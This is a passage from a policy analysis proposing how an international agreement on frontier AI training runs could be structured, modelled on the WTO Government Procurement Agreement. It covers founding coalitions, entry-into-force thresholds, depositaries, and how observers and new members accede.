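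One existing exemption from US antitrust law might apply. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they make voluntary agreements at the government's request, if the attorney general finds that a less anticompetitive agreement would not serve the purpose. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Nobody has tested whether it could cover a slowdown in AI training, and it would not protect companies from European regulators.

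An agreement among states would avoid most of these difficulties. Governments would negotiate the thresholds and conditions, and each would impose them on its own developers by law. Developers could lobby for the rules without making commitments to one another.

### Countersigned entries

The two approaches can be combined. Arvania would be the party to the agreement, and Tarn would countersign its own entry in Arvania's schedule. Tarn would confirm the facts in that entry, such as which affiliates it has and which data centres it uses. It would also agree to admit the evaluators, name an executive responsible for giving notice of training runs, and accept arbitration if it broke these promises.

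Evaluators would then have a contractual right to enter Tarn's premises, which would be useful if Arvania's law had gaps. Tarn would also find it harder to argue in court, as MetLife did, that it should never have been on the list. Tarn would make its promise to Arvania, not to Osprey. To keep it that way, neither company should sign on condition that the other does, because a court might see matching conditions as an agreement between rivals.

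Requiring developers to sign could let a company veto its own coverage. If an entry took effect only when Tarn signed it, Tarn could refuse, or delay until Arvania offered weaker conditions. Osprey would then demand the same. Other governments would be negotiating with the companies, and those most likely to hold out would be the ones with the most to hide or the largest lead to protect.

The EU code suggests a solution. Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only one chapter, but both remained subject to the AI Act. Arvania's schedule could similarly give Tarn 60 days to countersign, then take effect whether or not Tarn had signed. In return for signing, Tarn could get a simpler way to demonstrate compliance, such as one annual audit that every party accepts. Tarn could decline optional commitments, such as publishing its audit results, but not the duties to give notice and admit evaluators.

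A contract could also make the rules harder to change. In the 1980s American regulators promised favourable accounting treatment to healthy savings banks that took over failing ones. Congress abolished that treatment in 1989, and in 1996 the Supreme Court held that the government owed the banks damages for breaking its contracts. If Arvania later had to lower its compute threshold, Tarn might make a similar claim. The countersigned page should therefore allow Arvania to tighten the conditions, and the parties to amend the schedule, without Tarn's consent or any compensation.

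With those protections, a countersignature is worth having, because the agreement would not depend on it. A refusal by Tarn would also be useful, because the other parties would know before its next training run to check whether Arvania could legally compel the company to accept inspections.

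## Who would have to start the agreement, and where it would be lodged

The GPA works for a small group because outsiders do not share its main benefit. If three governments open their contracts to one another's firms, those firms gain new customers at once, and a fourth government that stays out gets nothing. The three lose only access to the contracts the fourth might have opened.

Safety conditions on AI training are different because they also protect people whose governments have promised nothing. If Arvania makes Tarn stop a training run for two months of testing, people everywhere are a little safer, but Tarn is delayed and a rival outside the agreement gains two months. Arvania also benefits directly, since an accident or theft at Tarn might well harm Arvania first. But if the most dangerous model comes from a developer outside the group, the members' own precautions will not protect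 them from it.

*Utilization of Plurilateral Agreements and Their Limitations* (Nakatomi, 2025) distinguishes agreements like the GPA, which keep their benefits for members, from "critical mass" agreements, which extend them to everyone. Under the Information Technology Agreement, governments removed tariffs on computers and similar products imported from any WTO member, including those that had not joined. They would do this only if few large traders could benefit without joining, so the agreement could start only when its participants accounted for about 90% of world trade in those products. The 29 governments that agreed to it in December 1996 accounted for about 83%, and enough others joined by the following spring to meet the threshold.

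Free-riding is especially hard to prevent when governments promise to regulate. RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, points out that governments write such promises into domestic law and usually apply them to all firms. Firms from countries that have not joined then benefit too. An AI agreement would therefore need a critical mass of developers, though a small group could still gain something from starting early.

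### Three possible founding groups

Training sites are almost as concentrated in the United States and China as the leading developers are. The research group Epoch AI estimated that in early 2025 about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified was in the United States and 15% was in China. Its data covered only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers, and later construction has probably changed the shares. Some other countries also matter as hosts. The United Arab Emirates announced plans in 2025 for a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and Chinese companies have rented advanced chips in data centres outside China.

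The first possible group is the United States and its allies. It would include most of the leading developers, most of the computing power and several countries that make chips or chipmaking machines. A similar group already exists in Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI supply chains, whose members signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

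They agreed on a common way to identify the technologies and infrastructure that AI depends on, and promised to protect them from theft, disruption and hostile control. The declaration proposes five working groups, on subjects such as "pro-innovation" policy, AI adoption and supply chain security, but none is devoted to making training runs safer. The coalition would be a convenient place to negotiate an AI agreement, but its members joined to build AI faster and more securely, and some might leave if it slowed their companies down.

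China would also distrust an agreement from this group. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the coalition an "exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain. Even so, the allies could adopt notification and safety conditions without China, because members would be safer from accidents at most of the leading companies. A strict cap would not be sensible without China, since Chinese developers might soon overtake them.

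The United States and China could instead begin together. An agreement between them could cover almost every leading developer, and neither would have to slow down while the other continued. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

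Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they wanted at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The clearest reported result was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) attributes this account to Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. That agreement does not require either country to tell the other about a training run.

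The meeting did not resolve their dispute over chips, and the United States had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access three days earlier, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. A government that believes this has a reason to avoid any agreement that might narrow that lead. Trump said in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulation meant to suppress the technology. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

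A developer could evade a purely bilateral agreement by training in a third country. Such an agreement would also exclude Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. Other governments might later be reluctant to join on terms that the two largest powers had written for themselves.

The third possibility is a group of middle powers without the United States or China. Its lists would be short, with Mistral and Cohere on them if the threshold were low enough, and Google DeepMind if the group allowed companies to be listed by the location of their headquarters. Such a group could start sooner than the others, and could settle the form of the schedules and train evaluators before a larger power joined.

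But the large powers might never join. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. It took effect in 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. Supporters say it strengthens the norm against the weapons, but it has brought no warheads under new inspection. Middle powers have more leverage over AI than the states that backed the treaty had over warheads. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory in AI chips. Using that leverage against the United States would be risky, though, because many of these governments depend on the United States for their defence.

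Japan and Britain could connect the groups because both signed the San Francisco Declaration and, according to the Dutch list, the Paris declaration. They could press for safety rules inside the American coalition while working on a common text with France, Canada and the Netherlands.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wants a much wider group. At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, he urged countries to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that accountability "must also reach the companies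 that build these systems" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

These proposals are close to the agreement considered here, but the Secretary-General cannot make governments negotiate. The participants in Barbados also called for investment in AI in poorer countries and for shared regional pools of chips, which a list of developers would not provide. A negotiation among all UN members would have to deal with those requests and would probably take longer than a year.

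### When the agreement should take effect

Many treaties contain a minimum-participation clause, under which the obligations begin only when enough governments have joined. The clause protects the first governments to join from having to meet the obligations alone. It can also let a government that has not joined keep the treaty from taking effect for everyone else.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. It opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, because eight of those states have not ratified it and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. An AI agreement could likewise require ratification by the United States and China, but then either could keep it from entering into force by doing nothing.

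A clause can instead require members to hold a certain share of some total. Suppose Arvania has 55% of the world's frontier computing capacity (the chips that developers could use for the largest training runs), Corland has 20%, Belmora has 12%, and ten smaller countries have 13% between them. The agreement would take effect once its members together had at least the required share of that capacity.

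| Share required | Governments that can block it alone | A group that could start it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | None | Corland, Belmora and most of the smaller countries |
| 60% | Arvania | Arvania and Belmora |
| 85% | Arvania and Corland | Arvania, Corland and Belmora |
| 90% | Arvania, Corland and Belmora | Those three and a few smaller countries |

A government has a veto if everyone else's shares add up to less than the requirement. If *s* is its share and *T* is the share required, it has a veto when

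*s* > 1 − *T*.

If the agreement can start only once countries with 60% of the capacity have ratified it, Arvania has a veto, because it has 55% and the others together have only 45%. Any requirement low enough to remove the veto, such as 40%, also allows the agreement to start without the country that has more than half the capacity.

If capacity were divided as Epoch AI estimates, with 75% in the United States, 15% in China and 10% elsewhere, a requirement that founding members hold 80% of it would let the United States start the agreement with a few allies. A requirement of 90% would give China a veto as well. In setting the percentage, the negotiators would in effect be deciding whether China had to be a founding member, even if the clause named no country.

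A government with a veto can demand concessions in return for giving it up. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States, with 36%, decided not to join, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which had 17%. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after the European Union had agreed to the terms on which Russia could enter the WTO. In the AI case, Arvania might demand a higher compute threshold or an exemption for Tarn.

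The negotiators would also have to decide whose capacity to count. Merrin trains in Corland, on chips that belong to an Arvanian company. If the clause counted chips by location, Corland could block the agreement without having a developer of its own. It would be better to count the capacity that each government's listed developers own or rent, because those are the companies whose conduct the government is promising to control. Shares also change quickly. The Kyoto Protocol avoided arguments about this by using figures for a past year, and an AI agreement could fix each government's share in an annex at signature.

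A fixed share would still be a crude measure of safety. DeepSeek's R1 suggests that a developer with a small part of the world's chips can come close to the frontier, so an agreement might cover 90% of capacity and still leave out a developer that trains a dangerous model.

The agreement would probably work best if it took effect in stages. The duty to give notice and exchange information could begin once three governments had joined, since it is a small burden and does not slow anyone down. Conditions that could delay a training run would begin once members had 80% of capacity, and any cap would begin at 90%. A government with a veto could then hold up the later duties but not the whole agreement.

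The clause should also specify what happens if the members never reach the required share. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that 12 countries signed in 2016, could not take effect until countries producing at least 85% of the group's combined output had ratified it. The United States produced about 60%, so the agreement could not take effect as written after it withdrew in January 2017. The other 11 countries still wanted access to one another's markets, so they agreed on a new version that needed only six ratifications, and it took effect in December 2018. An AI agreement could let its members vote after 18 months to begin the second stage anyway, though fewer might want to if the largest developers were still outside.

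### Why the WTO is an unlikely home

The GPA is in Annex 4 of the treaty that established the WTO, the annex for agreements that bind only some members. An AI agreement placed there would have an experienced secretariat and familiar procedures. But the WTO treaty allows members to add only a "trade agreement" to the annex, and only by consensus. A country with no AI industry and no intention of joining could therefore block the addition. It could also object that a treaty on the safety of training runs is not about trade. The GPA avoided this obstacle because it was part of the package that created the WTO. As Nakatomi notes, members have not added a new agreement to Annex 4 since.

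A group of members has been trying to bring an agreement on electronic commerce into the WTO. The agreement again failed to get consensus at the WTO's ministerial conference in Cameroon in March 2026, and its participants decided to go ahead among themselves. RSIS counts 66 participants and describes the arrangement as technically outside the WTO. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) counts 67, or about 40% of the WTO's membership.

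Their interim arrangements still relied on the WTO. The Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, would be the depositary, the official who keeps a treaty's text and receives governments' ratifications. The participants also planned a committee and wanted the WTO's staff to support the agreement, including in disputes.

India and Pakistan put the matter on the agenda of the WTO's General Council in July. Pakistan said that using WTO institutions for an agreement the members had not approved undermined their control of the organisation, though it said it had no objection to the agreement's substance. India asked what institutional basis the arrangements had, and warned that they could set a precedent with "fundamental ramifications". The United States and Brazil, which normally support agreements among some members, also questioned the agreement's status, and the United States said it was not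 a WTO agreement.

China and Singapore defended the arrangements. Okonjo-Iweala argued that her role was consistent with international law and that no WTO rule prevented it, but she urged the participants to settle their position with the other members. On 24 September the group circulated written answers to India's questions, but the argument continued at the General Council's October meeting. There the United States said the Director-General had no authority to act as depositary, and the EU disagreed, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026).

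The objectors have a point about the staff and the committee, since all members pay for the WTO and have a say in what it does. Their objection to the Director-General acting as depositary is weaker, because a depositary's duties are mostly clerical. But a government that wanted to delay an AI agreement could raise the same objections, and the argument over the depositary alone has already lasted months. The two governments that matter most for AI also took opposite sides in that dispute.

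### A free-standing treaty

An AI agreement should therefore be a separate treaty that does not depend on any organisation whose other members could object. Under the general law of treaties, one or more states can serve as depositary. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty named the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union as depositaries. The AI agreement's founders could choose a depositary that both Washington and Beijing would accept, such as Switzerland or Singapore, and pay for a small secretariat there.

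The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 500 treaties, but usually accepts only those of worldwide interest that are open to all states. An agreement that a few governments started, and that others had to negotiate to join, might not qualify. Its members could still use evidence from the UN's scientific panel on AI without putting the agreement's obligations to a vote of the whole UN.

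Lodging the agreement outside the WTO would make it harder to include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Taiwan is a party to the GPA, under the name Chinese Taipei, because the WTO admits "separate customs territories" as well as states. It is not a member of the UN, and China would oppose its joining a new treaty as a state. The founders could copy the "separate customs territories" wording, which China has already accepted at the WTO.

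A separate treaty would not free its members from WTO rules either. If they restricted trade in chips or AI services with countries outside the treaty, they might have to justify the restrictions under the WTO's national security exception.

It also would not remove the need for approval at home. Japan, the United States, the EU and others negotiated the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement outside the WTO, and most of them signed it in 2011. It needed only six ratifications to take effect but never got them. Nakatomi, who helped negotiate it for Japan, blames lobbying by European campaign groups for the EU's failure to ratify. In the United States, an ordinary treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. Congress approved the GPA through trade legislation instead, which needs only a majority in each house. Congress could approve an AI agreement the same way, in the same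 bill as the new law the United States would need anyway to control its developers.

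## How an observer becomes a party

Any of the groups that could start an AI agreement would leave out some governments whose developers matter, or soon might. Those governments would need a way to join later. The GPA's official timetable for joining is 18 months, but some governments have been negotiating for more than twenty years.

### From written notice to entry

Under Article XXI:4, any WTO member can become an observer by writing to the Committee on Government Procurement, which consists of the parties' representatives. The committee can refuse a request only if it comes from a government or organisation that is itself just an observer at the WTO. Observers can speak at meetings. In March 2025 the Dominican Republic, which is not a party, described its efforts to help small firms win public contracts, according to World Trade Scanner's *Costa Rica's and Albania's Accessions to the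 GPA 2012 Edge Closer* (2025). But only the parties can make decisions, and they can discuss confidential matters in restricted sessions, under a 1996 decision in the WTO's collection of GPA texts.

Some governments attend mainly to learn. The newest observers, Guatemala and Barbados, both told the committee that they wanted to bring their purchasing systems closer to international standards, as Freight News' *100th meeting of the Government Procurement Committee* reports. A government that wants to join takes these further steps:

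1. It applies in writing to the WTO's Director-General.
2. It makes an offer, listing the bodies, goods and services it would cover.
3. It answers a long checklist about its procurement law and attaches the law itself.
4. The parties question the offer and the law and ask for improvements, sometimes over several rounds.
5. Once the parties accept a final offer and the law conforms to the agreement, the committee adopts a decision stating the terms of entry.
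6. The government deposits its instrument of accession, a formal document accepting those terms. Under Article XXII:2 the agreement binds it on the 30th day afterwards.

The offer and the law go through separate reviews at the same time. Individual parties negotiate the offer with the applicant, while the parties review the law mostly as a group. The 18-month timetable, which the WTO's staff drew up in 2001, runs from the application to the committee's decision. The staff thought an applicant that needed fewer rounds of questions could save about six months.

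### How long governments have taken

| Government | Became observer | Applied | Became bound | Time since application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montenegro | 2012 | 2013 | 2015 | Under 2 years |
| United Kingdom | 2020 | 2018 | 2021 | 2½ years |
| New Zealand | 2008 | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |
| Australia | 1996 | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years |
| Ukraine | 2009 | 2011 | 2016 | 5 years |
| North Macedonia | 2013 | 2017 | 2023 | 6½ years |
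| Moldova | 2000 | 2002 | 2016 | 14 years |
| Costa Rica | 2015 | 2023 | Not yet | 3 years so far |
| China | 2002 | 2007 | Not yet | 19 years so far |
| Albania | 2001 | 2001 | Not yet | 25 years so far |
| India | 2010 | Has not applied | Not yet | None |

Britain applied to join in its own right before it became an observer, because the agreement already covered it as a member of the EU. It applied while still a member, and the committee approved its terms within a year. It became an observer only in February 2020, after leaving the EU (Djaghe). Britain could move quickly because it already had a list of covered bodies and a law that met the agreement's rules.

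Applicants without that advantage have often stalled. The World Bank's *Members of the GPA*, dated May 2015, lists 11 governments then negotiating to join. Moldova, Montenegro, New Zealand and Ukraine have since joined. The other seven, including Georgia, Jordan, Oman and Tajikistan, have not. Tajikistan let its talks lapse for several years and restarted them in 2025. Australia, which was not on the list, announced its bid the following month, according to Scoop's *Australia launches bid to join government procurement pact*. It has since joined, ahead of all seven.

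The same list names five more governments that had promised, when they joined the WTO, to begin negotiations on the GPA. Only North Macedonia has become a party. World Trade Scanner's *Committee Moves Ahead on Multiple Accessions to Government Procurement Agreement* reports that the parties welcomed its first offer as a good one. It still needed more than six years to become a party. The promises set no deadline for finishing negotiations, and governments that broke off talks lost nothing they already had.

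India is an observer but has never applied to join the GPA. It has used government purchasing to support domestic manufacturers and small firms, a practice the GPA would restrict. Yet it has opened some central government contracts to the United Arab Emirates and Britain through bilateral agreements. It seems to prefer choosing its partners, and observer status does not oblige it to apply for membership.

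### China's seven offers

According to *The WTO Regime on Government Procurement* (2011), China did little for almost five years about its 2001 promise to seek membership, until pressure from its trading partners led it to commit in April 2006 to making an offer by the end of 2007. It applied in December 2007 with an offer that Djaghe calls "very modest". China has since revised the offer six times, most recently in 2019.

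The revisions were substantial. China first added provincial governments in 2011. After its 2014 offer, it still told the parties that including more state-owned enterprises was hard, and asked them to take account of its position as a developing country (Djaghe). The 2019 offer added the remaining seven provinces and 16 state-owned enterprises, among them the national railway group and the Beijing and Shanghai subways. It also cut the threshold for construction by bodies outside central government from 15 million SDRs to 5 million. China had long maintained that it could not include military purchasing, but the 2019 offer listed the defence ministry and a military logistics department, for specified goods (Djaghe).

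The parties were not satisfied with the offer. USTR judged in 2020 that it showed progress but "remains far from acceptable", because of its thresholds, its exclusions, and the bodies and services it left out. China also wanted to wait two years after joining before applying the agreement, and to keep the option of requiring foreign suppliers to transfer technology. More than a year after receiving the offer, the parties reported that they needed more time to study it. Djaghe suggests that the first Trump administration's lack of interest in the GPA may have contributed to the delay.

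Negotiation improved China's offers. Djaghe reported in 2018 that China had told the parties it was revising its procurement system in line with the GPA, so the talks may also have had some effect within China. But none of the seven offers has given a foreign supplier a right to bid. If the parties to an AI agreement bargained in this way, they could spend years obtaining a better list of Chinese developers while the agreement covered none of them.

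### One objection is enough

Article XXII:2 lets a government join on terms "to be agreed between that Member and the Parties". Every party has to accept the terms, so any one of them can hold up the decision.

Costa Rica applied in September 2023 and made its first offer in March 2024, according to Marcasur's *Costa Rica's Accession to Government Procurement Agreement*. By January 2025, both Costa Rica and Albania had submitted what they called final offers, and the parties welcomed them at the committee's meeting in March. Costa Rica revised its offer in May and again in June. At the end of the year, one party still had concerns about Costa Rica, and two had concerns about Albania (Djaghe).

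The committee's annual report does not identify those parties or explain their concerns. In November 2025 the committee decided to publish many more of its papers, but it will release those on accession only after the applicant has joined. Jean Heilman Grier of Djaghe suggests that the United States may want both countries to restrict the access that firms from outside the agreement have to their contracts, as Switzerland and Liechtenstein had recently agreed to do. Her guess is plausible, since the Trump administration had already complained about such access.

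Albania otherwise faced little opposition. Its delegation held six bilateral meetings in Geneva in October 2025 and reported that almost all delegations supported its rapid entry (Permanent Mission of Albania in Geneva). At a later press conference, apparently in 2026, Albania's chief procurement official said that the EU considered the country's system ready but that entry was still under negotiation (Media and Information Agency, *Director General of the Public Procurement Agency Reida Kashta Says Albania Advances*). Neither Albania nor Costa Rica appears to have joined by early December 2026.

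Costa Rica's difficulties probably do not come from a lack of negotiating capacity. In August 2022 it also asked to join the trade agreement that replaced the Trans-Pacific Partnership. The members did not open talks until November 2024, but they substantially concluded the market access negotiations, including on government procurement, after about 15 months of active work, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Costa Rica's Accession to the CPTPP* (2026). The United States is not a member of that agreement, which is consistent with Grier's guess but does not prove it.

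The GPA has milder remedies for a party that dislikes an applicant's terms. Under Article XXII:14, it can let the applicant join and decline to apply the agreement between the two of them. It can also accept an imperfect offer and withhold some of its own contracts in return, as the EU did with Australia. Neither remedy would help a party that wanted to change how Albania treats firms from third countries, because that requires Albania to still be waiting to join.

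A veto over accession would do more harm in an AI agreement than in the GPA. Foreign firms miss some contracts while Albania waits to join, but if a country with a frontier developer had to wait, the developer could train without the agreement's safety conditions and expose every existing party to the result. A party could still be tempted to block that country's accession, for instance to obtain a concession on chips or military bases.

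### What an AI agreement could show its observers

An AI agreement could, like the GPA, admit observers on written notice, because its members would benefit if safety practices spread. It would have to be more careful than the GPA about sharing documents with observers. Procurement rules are useful to competitors mainly when they want to bid, but a notice that Tarn will begin a large training run in March could reveal its plans to a rival company or a foreign intelligence service.

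The agreement could divide its information as follows.

| Information | Observers | Governments applying to join | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedules, thresholds and safety conditions | All | All | All |
| Reported training runs | Yearly totals, in broad bands | The same | Notice of each run |
| Training of evaluators | Course materials | Places on the courses | Places on the courses |
| Accidents and near misses | A summary, after developers have fixed the weakness | The same | A prompt warning |
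| Test questions and methods for drawing out dangerous abilities | None | None | Accredited evaluators only |
| Model parameters, code and data centre security plans | None | None | Only what an inspection requires, on site |

This would show observers how a government words a duty to report training runs, and what evidence and how many staff a safety review requires. A country with no developer could use that to write its own law. It would not learn how to build a stronger model, or which tests a dangerous model had failed.

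Yearly totals can reveal whose training run was reported when the lists are short. If Arvania were the only party with developers and reported one run above 10^26 operations, an observer could often guess from public statements whether it was Tarn's or Osprey's. To make this harder, the secretariat could combine several countries' figures and publish them after a year's delay.

Parties would also need restricted sessions, which the GPA's 1996 decision already provides for. But if they met that way too often, observers would have little reason to attend and would learn less about how the rules worked in practice. A sensible rule would keep meetings open to observers unless they concerned a particular developer, an unpublished test or a weakness that someone could still exploit.

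### A first offer and the questions it would raise

Suppose Dorvia, an invented country, has observed the agreement for two years and now wants to join. It has one developer, Kestrel AI, whose largest training run used 2 × 10^25 operations. Its first offer might contain:

- Kestrel's name, its affiliates and the place where its managers approve training runs;
- the data centres that Kestrel uses, including any abroad;
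- a promise to add any other company in Dorvia that crosses the threshold;
- the exceptions it wants, such as training by its armed forces;
- the law that gives officials power over training, or a draft of it;
- the office that would receive notices and pass them to the other parties;
- any duties it wants to phase in, with a date for each.

In the GPA's checklist, applicants identify the legal changes they still have to make and state whether the agreement would apply directly in their courts or need a new law. For AI, the useful questions would be more specific, such as which official can stop a training run that has already started, how long that would take, and whether Kestrel could continue training while it appealed. If no official has that power, Dorvia should not be able to answer with a general policy on responsible AI.

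The parties would then ask for changes. Arvania might point out that Dorvia's list omits a defence contractor with thousands of advanced chips. Corland might ask why the exception for the armed forces extends to a university laboratory. Dorvia has only one developer and perhaps three data centres to discuss, so these talks would take much less time than those over China's provinces and state-owned enterprises. The hardest questions would probably be about military work and whether Dorvia's officials could really give Kestrel orders.

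An AI committee should decide on the application by a set date. For example, Dorvia could join automatically after 90 days unless a party objects in writing. An objection could only concern Dorvia's list, its law or its ability to enforce that law, and a two-thirds vote could overrule it. Article V of the GPA allows something similar on a much smaller scale, by letting the GPA's committee write procedures for voting on developing countries' requests for new or longer transitional measures.

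Arvania might refuse to sign an agreement that could admit Dorvia, its main adversary, over its objection. It would probably be most concerned about the notices and warnings that Dorvia would receive, and an AI version of the GPA's non-application clause could address that. Arvania could withhold its developers' confidential information from Dorvia, but could not prevent Dorvia from taking on obligations. In return, Dorvia could withhold Kestrel's information from Arvania, and both could accept evaluators from a third country. This would be worse than full cooperation, but Kestrel would still have to report its runs and meet the safety conditions.

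The final 30 days present a smaller problem. Kestrel could start its largest training run during the negotiations and finish it before Dorvia was bound. Dorvia should therefore provisionally apply the duty to give notice from the day it asks to join. The general law of treaties allows this, and governments applied the original General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally for nearly half a century. A run still in progress on the day Dorvia joined would have to meet the safety conditions from that day, because it might otherwise continue for months without them.

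### Duties that could begin later

Article V of the GPA allows developing countries easier terms for a limited period, if the parties agree. They can give domestic suppliers a price preference, require offsets, add particular government bodies or sectors in stages, or begin with a higher threshold. They can also delay a specific obligation while they prepare to meet it, for five years if they are among the least developed countries and for up to three years otherwise. They cannot delay the rule against favouring one party's suppliers over another's. The committee can extend these periods.

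New members have made little use of these terms. Four developing countries joined in the decade before April 2021, and only Moldova used a transitional measure, a higher threshold for two years (Djaghe). Armenia, Montenegro and Ukraine used none. The terms may matter more to Timor-Leste, which in 2025 became the first least developed country to apply. China did request special treatment, but its requests became another point of dispute. These few cases offer little evidence that phasing in duties speeds up entry, though they cannot show what the option was worth to governments that never applied.

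The parties to an AI agreement should decide who needs more time by looking at what a government cannot yet do, rather than at its country's income. A poor country might host one of the world's largest data centres, and a rich one might have nobody qualified to inspect such a facility. Dorvia might reasonably take two years to build its own inspectorate, provided that it admitted other parties' evaluators in the meantime. It could also phase in civil penalties, or the requirement that companies far from the frontier report smaller training runs.

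A new party should not be able to postpone notice of large training runs, access for evaluators or the power to stop a run. These correspond to the one rule that Article V of the GPA does not let a new party delay. The two years that China wanted before applying the GPA would be long enough for Kestrel to train several models.

A temporarily higher threshold would need a limit as well. At 3 × 10^25 operations, Kestrel's largest run so far would fall below it, and Dorvia would join the agreement with nothing to supervise. The parties could allow a higher threshold only for companies that Dorvia had not named in its schedule. Each concession should end on a fixed date, without waiting for a review. Article V requires the GPA committee to review every five years how the article is working, but the committee has never done so.

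### When an observer's developers catch up

Under the GPA, a government can remain an observer indefinitely. India has been one since 2010, and the parties lose only the chance to sell more to it. Suppose instead that Dorvia remains an observer of the AI agreement and never applies to join. Kestrel's largest training run is still 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. If that figure grows fourfold every year, Kestrel will cross 10^25 in about 20 months.

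If Dorvia applied on that day and took as long as Australia did with the GPA, Kestrel would have four more years to grow before the agreement covered it. At the same growth rate, its largest run would then use about 2.6 × 10^27 operations. Growth might well slow before then, but the agreement would depend on that slowdown.

Dorvia would also have some advantages over a government that had ignored the agreement. It would know which safety conditions were delaying Tarn and Osprey, and for roughly how long. Kestrel could advertise to customers and researchers that it had no such delays. Kestrel could also adopt the easy conditions voluntarily and claim to meet international standards.

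The GPA's 1996 decision offers a partial answer. It lets the committee set conditions for observers, including what information they must provide. An AI agreement could require each observer to report once a year the largest training run in its territory and any company that expected to cross the threshold within the next 12 months. These reports would be less reliable than a party's, since nobody could inspect Kestrel to check them. But the parties could use them to decide when to begin talking to Dorvia, and a government that knowingly filed a false report would be taking a diplomatic risk.

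Once Kestrel crossed the threshold, Dorvia could have six months to apply. If it did not, it would lose access to everything except published documents. Expelling it would be a mistake, because the parties would lose regular contact with the outside government they most needed to persuade. Losing access might not move Dorvia much, because observers would never have received the most valuable information. No rule about observers can force such a country to join, so the agreement needs to give it other reasons.

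### Negotiated entry or fixed terms

Many treaties let states join without negotiating. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a state joins by depositing an instrument of accession and accepting the same text as everyone else. France and China joined this way in 1992, more than twenty years after the treaty took effect, and no existing party could demand a better offer from either.

Fixed terms suit AI better in one respect, because most of the duties need not vary between parties. Under the GPA, a government balances the contracts it opens against another party's offer. It does not have to do this with notice of a training run or access for an evaluator. If the agreement specifies which companies a government must list, Dorvia has little to negotiate apart from exceptions and phase-ins.

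Entry can still be slow under common standards, however, if the members decide when an applicant has met them. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement in June 2020 and opened it to other economies. South Korea asked to join in September 2021 and became a member in May 2024. China applied in the autumn of 2021 and was still pursuing membership in 2026, as were Canada and the United Arab Emirates, according to Marcasur's *Costa Rica Advances Toward Membership in Global Digital Trade Bloc*.

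Removing the members' decision could let a state join before it has the necessary inspection arrangements or laws in place. The NPT requires states without nuclear weapons to conclude a further agreement on inspections, normally within 18 months of starting to negotiate it. North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985, but its inspection agreement did not take effect until April 1992, so for more than six years inspectors could not properly check it. Dorvia could similarly join an AI agreement at once, receive confidential notices about Tarn's training runs, and put off passing the law it needs to control Kestrel.

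The GPA's usual accession process is too slow for AI. Montenegro's entry, among the fastest in the table, took about 20 months, nearly three times the seven-month lead that Finke assumes American models have over Chinese ones. The threshold in an offer would also go out of date during the talks. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling to a third each year, a training run of about 2 × 10^24 operations at the end of an 18-month negotiation could match one of 10^25 at the start. New members should therefore accept the threshold in force when they join, and any later changes to it, rather than negotiate their own.

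The better design starts duties before privileges. Dorvia would deposit its instrument and, 30 days later, take on the standard duties of listing every developer above the current threshold, reporting their large runs, admitting evaluators and applying the safety conditions. Its law would have to be in force by then. The existing parties could not refuse Dorvia or ask it for unrelated concessions. They would have six months to review its list and law, and Dorvia would receive confidential notices and a vote only after passing that review. It could request an exception or a phase-in, but the standard duties would apply in full until the parties agreed.

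This removes most of the reward for delay on both sides. An existing party that prolonged the review could keep Dorvia out of confidential meetings, but could not leave Kestrel unsupervised. Dorvia would not be negotiating its terms of entry, so it would have no reason to hold back its best offer. Some governments would dislike taking on duties before they had a vote, and a powerful one might insist on negotiating anyway. If China or the United States insisted, the parties would probably have to agree. They could still make the talks safer by asking for notice of large training runs from the first day, and by refusing to let talks on the remaining terms last twelve years.

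## What members would gain from one another

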